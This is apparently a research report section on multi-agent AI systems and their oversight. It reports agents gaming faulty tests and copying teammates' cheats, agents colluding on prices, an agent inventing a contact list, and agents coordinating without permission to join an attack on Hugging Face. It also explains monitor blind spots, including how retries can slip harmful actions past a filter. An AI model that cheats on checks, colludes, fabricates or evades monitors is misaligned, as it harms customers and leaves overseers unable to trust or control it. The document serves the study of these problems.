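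The best-known catalogue of these failures is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) by Cemri and colleagues. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they collected more than 1,600 annotated records from seven popular frameworks for building teams of agents. They identified 14 types of failure in three groups: poor system design, breakdowns between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) reports that breakdowns between agents and missing checks were the most common.

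*From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) summarises what appears to be an earlier version of the study, in which clearer roles and better orchestration didn't solve the problem. Cemri and colleagues also concluded that better models alone won't be enough. Their records come from older models, so the exact mix of failures has probably changed, but their conclusion is plausible for cases like the Sydney trip. A more capable booking agent might ask for the departure city, but it still wouldn't have the information the chatbot had left out.

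Small errors can also accumulate as agents pass work along. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, then answer factual questions using each new version. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. On average, each rewrite lost only about 6% of the remaining correct answers, which a check on a single rewrite could easily miss.

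An error spreads faster if an agent receives it from several other agents. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models this by multiplying the chances that an agent resists each exposure. For example, if an agent has a 20% chance of adopting an error from one other agent, its chance after receiving it from three is 1 − 0.8^3, or about 49%. The three may all have copied the error from one source, in which case their agreement is no evidence that it's true.

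### Agents with competing goals

Conflict can occur even when every agent does exactly what its principal wants. Suppose five companies each have an agent that manages their fishing on a shared lake. The lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever is left after each month's catch doubles, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tonnes a month, the fishing can continue forever. If one takes 20 while the others take 10, only 40 tonnes remain, which grow back to 80. If all five then take 16 tonnes, because each expects the others to take more, the lake is empty.

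Hammond and colleagues describe a test called GovSim, in which language-model agents share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. In a separate military simulation where agents controlled eight countries, all five models tested showed some form of escalation, even from neutral starting conditions.

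These models date from 2024 or earlier, and results differ between models. In another experiment that Hammond and colleagues report, agents played a repeated game in which cooperating left the individual worse off but helped the group, and later generations inherited successful strategies. Groups of Claude agents cooperated about 80–90% of the time. GPT-4 groups started at around 70% and declined, while Gemini groups were often below 60%.

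Aligning each agent better with its company's wishes wouldn't save the lake, because the companies want different things. They need a shared rule, such as a catch limit, and no single company can impose one on the others.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

Collusion is the opposite problem. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. After each round, an agent could see both prices and its own firm's sales and profit, and it wrote plans for its next turn. The agents were told to maximise long-run profit, and the instructions didn't suggest cooperating. They couldn't exchange messages, and neither was told that its competitor was a computer.

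Prices quickly settled above the competitive level. The demand formula in the simulation shows why this can pay. In its simplest version, if the firms charge p1 and p2, the first firm sells:

100 × e^((2 − p1)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p1)/0.25) + e^((2 − p2)/0.25) + 1)

Each unit costs 1 to make. If the firms compete fully, both charge about 1.47 and earn about 22 per round. If one owner controlled both, each would charge about 1.92 and earn about 34. A firm that cuts its price to 1.60 while its competitor stays at 1.92 earns about 41 in that round. But if the cut starts a price war that brings both prices down to 1.47, the firm gains about 7 once and then earns more than 11 less in every later round than if both had stayed at 1.92.

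The agents' behaviour fitted this logic. On average, they answered a competitor's price cut with cuts of their own, which faded over several rounds. Fish and colleagues also replaced some agents' written plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and those agents then set substantially higher prices. This result is better evidence than the plans alone, because a model's written reasoning may not cause its behaviour.

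Small changes in the instructions also affected prices. Across 21 runs with each of two prompts, agents set higher prices when the prompt repeated that they should protect profits than when it mentioned that lower prices usually increase sales. With the first prompt, total profits came close to what a monopolist would earn. A company could therefore raise prices with an instruction that looks innocent.

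Fish and colleagues found the same pattern with the much newer GPT-5.2 and when the two firms used different pricing agents. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several products divided the market between them instead.

Collusion between AI agents on price depends on the agents being fairly similar. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that identical agents raised prices 22% above the competitive level. The markup fell to 10% when the agents differed in how much they valued future profits, and to 7% when they had unequal access to data. Adding more competitors also broke up the collusion. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one did not break it up, because one agent led on price and the other followed.

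### How cheating spreads through a team

Bad behaviour can also spread between agents, whatever their goals. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments, fixing the design and main analysis of each in advance.

Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade workarounds, such as code that recognises the faulty test and returns the answer it expects, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent followed the rules if it submitted correct code or reported the fault, and cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

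In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' earlier code. Software usually labelled code "accepted" or "rejected" based on whether it passed the tests, so it accepted cheating solutions and rejected honest ones.

The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments. The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

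| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, before anyone had submitted work | 33% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

The 33% in the second row came largely from one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated.

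An accepted cheat could encourage copying by suggesting that the system permits cheating and by showing other agents code that passes when every correct solution fails. The same cheat spread more when the record labelled it accepted, so permission matters. But most agents also copied cheats that the software had labelled rejected, which suggests that the demonstration matters too. A reviewer that catches a cheat but leaves it where other agents can read it may still help it spread. Vaid didn't test whether deleting rejected cheats would solve this.

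The habit also carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, 70% cheated again on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed, with rates of 39% and 32%. Starting a new agent may therefore remove much of the influence, at least if the notes it receives don't contain the cheat.

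Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, each containing one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Every agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without any labels. On one programming problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Some of that gap may have other causes, because the number of cheating neighbours an agent had depended partly on earlier rounds.

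On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents counted cheated, even though those networks also contained a planted cheater. So one cheat doesn't always spread through a large network, and a company that tested its agents on only one problem could overestimate or underestimate how readily cheating spreads.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, especially early on. In the networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without. In smaller teams, after a chat message named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it. When agents could see one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A similar note in the shared record instead of the chat had almost no effect.

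Models differed widely. One accepted cheat in the record raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. That result may not hold for Claude models generally, because Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

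The study's total of 20,111 counts an agent once for each round it worked, so the number of distinct agents is smaller. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and in most experiments the first cheat was planted. The results are strong evidence that exposure to cheating can make these agents cheat, but they don't show how often a first cheat would appear in a company's own system.

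These results weaken the case for testing agents only in isolation. A developer that tested GPT-5.6 Luna alone would have recorded a 7% cheating rate and had no warning of the 94% rate.

### Why agents fail at the same time

Many organisations ask several agents the same question and take the majority answer. This works well if their mistakes are independent. If three agents are each wrong 10% of the time, at least two will be wrong on the same question only 2.8% of the time.

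Now suppose half of each agent's mistakes come from a blind spot they all share. All three are then wrong together on at least 5% of questions, and the majority is wrong on about 5.8%. Adding a hundred more agents with the same blind spot would not bring the error rate below 5%.

Agents often share blind spots because so many of them run on a few underlying models. Hammond and colleagues say there are so few because leading models are expensive to build, and add that developers train different models on overlapping data. Choosing another company's model therefore gives only limited protection against shared blind spots. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

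Discussion can add to the problem. Developers train models to be agreeable with users, and an agent may defer to other agents in the same way. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents criticised one another's forecasts until the correct minority view disappeared. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that larger models can make this worse because their arguments are more persuasive. It reports that large models reached near-total consensus and corrected few errors, while small ones stayed more independent.

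Reid and colleagues suggest collecting each agent's answer before it sees the others' answers, and assigning one agent to argue against the majority. Collecting answers this way prevents agents from copying each other, but it can't remove a mistake they would all have made independently.

### When teams catch errors

Teams can also correct mistakes that one agent would miss. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, including financial analysis, web research and programming. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave teams and single agents the same total computing budget.

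| Structure | How the agents work | Average success | Average rounds of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Independent | Agents work separately and software joins their answers | 37.0% | 11.4 |
| Decentralised | Agents debate and reach a consensus | 47.7% | 26.1 |
| Centralised | An orchestrator assigns and checks the work | 46.3% | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator, plus direct contact between agents | 45.2% | 44.3 |

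On average, even the best team barely beat a single agent, but results varied widely between tasks. On financial analysis, a centralised team scored 63.1% against 34.9% for a single agent, because separate agents could study company filings, news and operations at the same time. On planning tasks in Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, which scored 56.8% against 17.0% for independent agents. One task needed three quick steps: look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object. The team assigned separate agents to research the recipe and check the inventory, which added messages but no useful information.

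The study also reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. Kim and colleagues estimated these figures from records of the runs. They measure the extra work caused by coordination failures, not the number of wrong answers. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

Teams in which an orchestrator or other agents reviewed the work reduced factual errors by 22.7% on average, and by 31.4% on financial analysis. Independent teams had 4.6% more errors than a single agent, but they were a weak form of teamwork because nothing compared their answers or took a vote. Centralised teams were particularly good at catching omissions, which fell to 8.3% from between 15.8% and 25.2%.

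More contact between agents isn't always better. The hybrid teams had a coordination failure rate of 12.4%, compared with 1.8% for centralised teams. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* summarises other research with similar findings. When researchers planted faulty agents, teams with a hierarchy coped better than teams that relied on discussion among equals. Moderately sparse communication also worked best, because it let useful information through while limiting the spread of errors.

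A team of agents is most likely to be worth using when the task divides into separate parts and someone can check each part before the others rely on it. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Newer models will exceed that rate on more tasks, which weakens the case for using a team just to improve accuracy.

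Mixing models is a less dependable remedy than checking. In a small follow-up by Kim and colleagues, centralised teams of mixed models scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. Decentralised mixed teams scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger member. A deployer who mixes models to make their mistakes less alike may have to accept weaker average performance.

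### What has happened outside the laboratory

There is much less evidence from deployed systems, partly because organisations still rarely connect agents on purpose. Reid and colleagues found that companies' customer-facing systems often run only one agent at a time. When one agent hands a customer to another, it passes on the whole conversation, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. In Anthropic's office shop, the agent acting as CEO shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots, which is a small example of correlated failure.

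The strongest real-world evidence concerns prices, but it comes from older software. In 2017, German petrol stations began widely adopting automatic pricing algorithms. Hammond and colleagues report that adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competing stations and by 9% across all markets with competition. These algorithms weren't language models, so the case shows that automated pricing can harm customers, but not that today's agents do. Fish and colleagues note that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have recently adopted generative AI pricing tools, but give no evidence of collusion.

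The AI Village, an ongoing public experiment, is closer to how a company might use a team of agents. It gives models from several developers their own computers, email accounts and memories, and a shared chat. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. According to Reid and colleagues, o3 asked a Claude Sonnet agent to look up the list, and that agent created an empty file with the list's name. The others then treated the file as proof that the list existed.

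The four agents each spent more than eight hours over four days looking for a list. People repeatedly told them that it didn't exist, but they kept searching until someone stepped in and stopped them. The error spread even though the team included models from different companies.

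## Can oversight keep up as the number of agents grows?

Someone eventually stopped the four agents in the AI Village. With a thousand agents, nobody may be looking at the right four.

A hypothetical company runs 1,000 agents that each take 200 actions a day, and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to check each action. Checking all 200,000 actions would take 1,667 hours a day, the work of about 208 full-time reviewers. If the company doubled its agents, it would need twice as many reviewers.

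The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of agents. Among n agents there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might affect each other, so 10 agents make 45 pairs and 1,000 make 499,500. Most of those pairs will never interact, but someone has to know which ones do.

Hiring more people also doesn't solve the problem of speed. Reid and colleagues point out that a failure can spread through a system of agents before a person can intervene, and that procedures for referring problems to a manager become overloaded because they were designed for a human pace. They argue that oversight has to rely more on built-in limits and on controls that grow with the system.

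### Ways to review less

Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the company's actions is harmful, or 20 a day. Suppose also that a summary takes two minutes to read, that the riskiest 2% of actions include 80% of the harmful ones, and that an AI monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The table shows how many of the 20 harmful actions would reach reviewers under different approaches.

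| What people review each day | Items | Full-time reviewers | Harmful actions included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 200,000 | 208 | 20 |
| A random 2% of actions | 4,000 | 4 | 0.4 on average |
| The riskiest 2% of actions | 4,000 | 4 | 16 |
| A summary of each agent's day | 1,000 | 4 | Depends on the summaries |
| Alarms from an AI monitor | 2,018 | 2 | 18 |

Random samples are good for measuring common faults. If an error affected 1% of all actions, the sample would contain about 40 examples every day. Sampling also makes it easier to find flaws shared by agents with the same specification. But a rare harmful action would appear in the sample only about once every two and a half days, after the agent had already taken it.

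Reviewing actions according to their risk works much better for the same effort, provided the company can tell which actions are risky. Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code does this with fixed categories. It lets the agent read files, and edit those inside the user's project, without a check, but sends shell commands, web requests and new sub-agents to a monitor.

A company can also have people review the tasks on which an agent seems most likely to fail. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites research on two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work but only 29.6% of the second's. The second system probably gave better signals about which of its answers were wrong. A company that chose between them on accuracy alone could have to review about a third more work.

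Summaries save time, but the reader sees only what the writer thought worth including. An agent's summary of its own work is especially weak, even if the agent is honest. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues formally that if two situations look identical to a system, its reports on them will be identical too, so the reports can't reveal the difference. The agent that paid the false caterer would summarise a genuine payment and a fraudulent one in the same words. A separate model that could see the supplier's earlier bank details might write a more useful summary.

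### Why most alarms are false

An AI monitor can read every action, which no affordable team of people could do. But of the company's 2,018 daily alarms, only 18 are real. The monitor flags just 1% of harmless actions, but there are 199,980 of those, so it produces about 2,000 false alarms. This is the base-rate problem: when harm is rare, even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. In general:

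share of alarms that are real = πc / (πc + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of actions that are harmful, c is the share of harmful actions the monitor catches, and f is the share of harmless actions it flags. Improving c barely raises the share of alarms that are real. A monitor that caught all 20 harmful actions would still have only 20 real alarms out of 2,020. Cutting f from 1% to 0.01% would leave about 20 false alarms, so almost half of the alarms would be real.

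The table's estimate of two reviewers is also optimistic, because it assumes that each alarm takes only 30 seconds to review. If it takes five minutes to find out what an agent was doing, the company needs 21 reviewers. They would see more than a hundred false alarms for every real one, which could cause the same fatigue as constant requests for approval.

Published tests often hide this problem because they contain far more attacks than a company would normally face. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) examines eleven evaluations of software that looks for signs of hijacking in an agent's record of tool calls. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

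They then tested several detectors themselves. One gave a hijacked session a higher suspicion score than a normal session about 88% of the time. It would look excellent on a test in which half the sessions were attacks, since about 80% of its alerts would be true. If 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At one attack in 10,000 sessions, it would raise roughly 2,500.

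Detectors can also fail when the setting changes. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on one benchmark, and none did better than chance on a second, although one of the designs was almost perfect when they trained and tested it on the second benchmark. AlignmentCheck, which uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's goal, was trained on neither benchmark but did much better on the second than the detectors trained on the first. With an open model, however, it would still have raised about nine false alerts for every true one at a 2% attack rate.

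Predicting harm before it happens is also hard. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) set two standards that it called lenient: a model should miss no more than 25% of unethical actions, and at least 70% of its alarms should be correct. No model met both, even when 8% of cases were assumed to be unethical.

### How a monitor works in practice

Anthropic has published error rates for an early version of auto mode's monitor, which works in two stages. A quick filter outputs only yes or no and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model checks the action again, this time reasoning before it decides.

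Of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, the first-stage filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5%, while the two stages together wrongly flagged 0.4%. But adding the second stage also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true two-stage miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

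At the invented company, this design would need about 17,000 careful checks a day instead of 200,000. It would produce about 800 false alarms and catch 16 or 17 of the 20 harmful actions, so only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

Anthropic makes false alarms tolerable by sending few alarms to a person. The monitor blocks the action and gives the agent a reason, and the agent usually finds another way to continue. The user hears about refusals only after three in a row or 20 in a session, so a false alarm usually means just one retry. But an agent set on a harmful action also gets several attempts. If the monitor missed 17% of attempts independently, at least one of three would get through about 43% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and Anthropic instructs the agent not to work around a refusal, but allowing retries still gives a persistent agent some chance of getting a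 harmful action through.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A request to tidy up code changes, for example, doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite a project's shared history. Better detection of dangerous commands wouldn't fix this, because the monitor misinterpreted what the user meant.

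Even so, a monitor may do better than the people it replaces. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison favours the monitor, as the experiment with planted commands did, but it is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

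### Can a weaker system supervise a stronger one?

So far the monitor has only had to recognise harm when it sees it. That becomes harder if the agent is more capable than the monitor, or than any person who might check its work. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways that weaker overseers, human or AI, can supervise stronger systems. Its best-known methods are:

- Debate: two models argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge decides between them.
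- Recursive reward modelling: AI systems help to evaluate other AI systems, in a hierarchy that ultimately rests on human judgement.
- Process supervision: the overseer checks each step of the work instead of only the result.

According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), it is too early to rank these methods for agents in real use. The evidence for debate is mostly theoretical. Process supervision has worked in mathematics and programming, where someone can often check the answer to a step, but many of an agent's steps have no answer that can be checked.

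In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how quickly oversight fails as the gap in ability between the overseer and its opponent widens. They had models play games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from escaping or deceiving it. They rated the models on the Elo scale from chess, where a player D points behind wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)). A player 400 points behind therefore wins about 9% of the time.

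The researchers fitted curves relating models' general Elo ratings, which came from a public leaderboard, to their skill in particular games. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against an opponent whose general rating was 400 points higher than the overseer's.

| Game | The overseer's job | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debating models is right | 51.7% |
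| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly an enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

The result for debate is the least impressive of the four, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. More promisingly, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no better at winning over the judge. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, mainly because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked. Those backdoors were no harder to spot. The choice of task therefore matters a great deal, and Engels and colleagues recommend designing oversight so that the overseer has the easier job and gains more from being smarter.

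They also studied nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises an even stronger one. All the steps must succeed, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose the strongest system is 800 points ahead of the trusted model, but the overseer's job is easier than the attacker's, which gives the overseer a 400-point advantage. In the simplest version of their model, oversight succeeds 9% of the time with one step, 25% with two, and 33% with four, after which more steps lower the success rate. If the overseer's job is no easier than the attacker's, a single step is best because extra steps only add chances to fail.

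These estimates don't measure the odds of controlling a real agent, because the games are simple, the models are now old, and the attackers were only following instructions to deceive. The experiments also tested one step at a time, so the nested results come from fitted curves. The finding most likely to last is that adding layers of oversight helps only under certain conditions.

Later work has moved towards methods for agents already in use. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a protocol with formal guarantees for agents that take a series of actions. The protocol draws on conformal methods, which use past cases to set a threshold that keeps the error rate below a chosen level. Such guarantees usually require new cases to resemble the old ones, which is hard to ensure when an agent keeps encountering new tools and tasks.

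*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. The monitors companies do use, such as the one in auto mode, are simpler. The paper also reports no known research on how people could oversee very large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments agents produce when doing AI research.

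### When the monitor makes the same mistakes

A monitor is most useful if it notices what the agent missed. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models' mistakes overlap beyond what chance would produce. A simplified version of their measure is:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

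Agreement here means both models are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5% of questions rather than the 1% expected by chance. If one monitors the other, it will get wrong 55% of the questions the other gets wrong, even though its overall error rate is only 10%. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model gives and how confident it is.

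The researchers had nine models judge written answers from a range of other models without seeing the correct answers. Every judge tended to give higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% against the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

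Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The study covers only multiple-choice questions and models from early 2025 or before, and it doesn't show what causes the trend. If the trend has continued, companies must choose between a weaker monitor, which may make different mistakes from the agent but miss subtle harm, and a stronger one, which understands more but makes more of the same mistakes as the agent.

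Differences between models also helped in training. When a strong model learned from a weaker model's answers, it improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. On average, the strong model's accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, higher than the weaker model's.

Some systems ask two agents the same question and call a person only when they disagree. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) tested this kind of signal on 82,332 cases in a triage system. Each agent was wrong about 19% or 20% of the time. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in 3.8% of cases, but both were wrong in 13.4%. The agents agreed in 57% of the cases that the system got wrong, so checking for disagreement would have missed those errors.

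Monitors that rely on the same evidence can also fail together, even if they reason differently. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) describes three strong models that judge a payment by reading the same invoice email, and argues that they amount to one monitor. A fraudster who writes a convincing email can fool all three. It would be better to have one monitor read the invoice and another compare the bank details with earlier payments, which the fraudster can't change.

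For a related reason, Anthropic gives its monitor the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's own explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something. Anthropic also withholds the web pages and files the agent has read, which may contain instructions from an attacker. It found that adding this material made the monitor worse at catching actions that went too far. But these limits mean that if an agent cancels a particular job, the monitor may be unable to tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

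### Who checks the monitor?

A company can easily measure its monitor's false alarms, because people look at the alarms, but misses are much harder to measure. At the hypothetical company, two of the nearly 198,000 actions that the monitor doesn't flag each day are harmful. Someone who checked 1,000 random unflagged actions every day would find a harmful one about once every 100 days.

IT Brief UK reports that the monitor OpenAI uses on its own coding agents covered tens of millions of agent runs over five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, but that OpenAI can't yet confidently measure how much misbehaviour the monitor misses. A low number of alerts could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor is missing misbehaviour.

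In practice, developers can test oversight by planting attacks and counting how many the monitor catches. Anthropic had Apollo Research insert artificial attacks into records of real coding work, then improved the monitor, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. In a second round, with attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved monitor caught about half of the attacks the earlier version would have missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version would have caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

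It was important to use unseen attacks because otherwise Anthropic could have fixed only the examples it already knew about. But planted attacks cover only the kinds of harm that testers can imagine, and deliberate attacks may be easier or harder to spot than an overeager agent's mistakes.

If another AI watches the monitor, that AI has to be trustworthy too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that nobody has verified the alignment of the AI systems that do the overseeing, and calls this a core research gap. Putting a person at the top helps, but the person isn't fully independent either. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that an AI trained on flawed human judgements will repeat the flaws in its own work, and that human reviewers are unlikely to catch those errors. Outside evidence, such as a bank statement or a phone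 call to the supplier, is a better check than another opinion because it can show that the agent, the monitor and the manager were all wrong.

### Harm that no single agent reveals

Suppose each of the company's agents may refund up to £50 without approval, and a customer finds wording that gets any of them to refund £40. If the customer uses it on 300 agents, the company loses £12,000. A monitor that checks each agent separately would find only ordinary refunds within the limit. A simple count of refunds per customer would reveal the problem without AI.

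Reid and colleagues argue that governance has to cover the whole system of agents, because some failures can't be understood by examining each agent separately. This is also true of failures among cooperating agents. In Vaid's experiments, agents copied cheating from their teammates' work, so a monitor without access to that work would have missed the cause.

Companies can set limits for the whole group of agents, such as a cap on total refunds or on emails to one address. They can also add checks where agents hand work to each other. Claude Code's monitor reviews a sub-agent's full history when the sub-agent returns its results, because something the sub-agent read while working may have hijacked it. If the history looks suspicious, the monitor attaches a warning for the agent that receives the results.

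Restricting contact between agents makes the task smaller. If the company divides its 1,000 agents into 100 teams of ten and lets only the team leaders communicate across teams, 9,450 pairs can interact instead of 499,500. This works only if the agents stay within their assigned channels.

During an OpenAI test in July 2026, about 1,200 agents coordinated without permission, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI team had noticed unauthorised behaviour in May, and that staff who investigated an alert on 27 June decided not to stop the test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt later had six days at OpenAI to work out what the agents had done (*Brief independent investigation of agents'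 behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Reading the more than 70,000 messages and files at 30 seconds each would have taken 583 hours, but three people working eight hours a day for six days had only 144. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, including one that had taken part in the attack. The investigators didn't believe this agent had deceived them, but they had no way to confirm that.

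## How can an agent's actions be traced to whoever is responsible?

Suppose a small hotel in Lisbon receives forty automated bookings in an hour, followed by thirty-nine cancellations. The owner can't tell whether thirty-nine separate travellers cancelled or one agent reserved forty rooms while it compared prices. Whoever runs the agent may have a complete log of what it did, but the owner doesn't know whom to ask for it.

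*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines three measures that would improve visibility: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Visibility here means information about who uses agents, and where, why and how.

### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

An agent identifier is a record attached to an agent's output, such as a line in a booking request showing that an agent sent it. It can be general or unique to one running copy of an agent. Chan and colleagues suggest linking it to an "agent card" that describes the underlying system, including test results and past incidents; the particular agent, including its tools, permissions and goal; and the people and companies behind it.

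Agents can be monitored in real time without anyone storing their activity. By 2024, some cloud providers were monitoring business customers' use of language models for abuse while promising not to log it. Identifiers would let a monitor connect the activity of several agents, for example to notice that the prices set by competing firms' agents move together.

Activity logs let people investigate an agent's actions afterwards. If an agent sent forty requests to a hotel, the hotel's booking system would record them, while the deployer's log would also contain the agent's instructions and the other hotels it contacted. Some harms, such as bias in an agent that screens job applicants, appear slowly, so a log may have to be kept for years after the agent is retired.

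| Measure | What it contains | Who holds it | Progress since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | The fact that an agent is acting, and optionally which one and for whom | The deployer attaches it; services and other parties see it | Payment protocols identify agents to shops; software vendors sell agent registries |
| Real-time monitoring | Automated checks of inputs and actions | The deployer can check everything; a service can check only the requests it receives | OpenAI and Anthropic monitor their own coding agents |
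| Activity log | Stored inputs, actions and results, in summary or in full | The deployer and each service keep their own | Agent software often keeps logs, but making them tamper-proof is an open problem |

Several of the new identity systems deal with payments, and *Provable Authority* (2026) describes three of them. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the user signs a mandate tied to the contents of a particular transaction. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets merchants verify agents, and the Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, standardises how agents check out. Outside payments, Jadhav (2026), in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*, reports on a platform that combines software controls on what agents can access with optional monitoring in hardware.

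### Proving who an agent is and what it may do

Authentication proves who someone is, and authorisation establishes what they may do. A passport authenticates a hotel guest, while a key card authorises whoever holds it to open a room.

An agent can authenticate itself with a digital signature. It uses a secret number, called a private key, to compute a signature from the text of a message. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has changed even a single character of the message.

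Many agents don't authenticate themselves. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes people sharing their passwords with agents. The agent then appears in every log as the person, so nobody can tell later which of them did what. The same happens when an agent runs under someone's laptop account.

Developers also give agents API keys, strings of characters that let anyone who has them use a service, so a key doesn't prove who is using it. API keys give broad access and may work for years, and people often leave them unprotected in files and logs. NIST recommends short-lived tokens that cover only a narrow task. Software can also tie a token to a private key, so that a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

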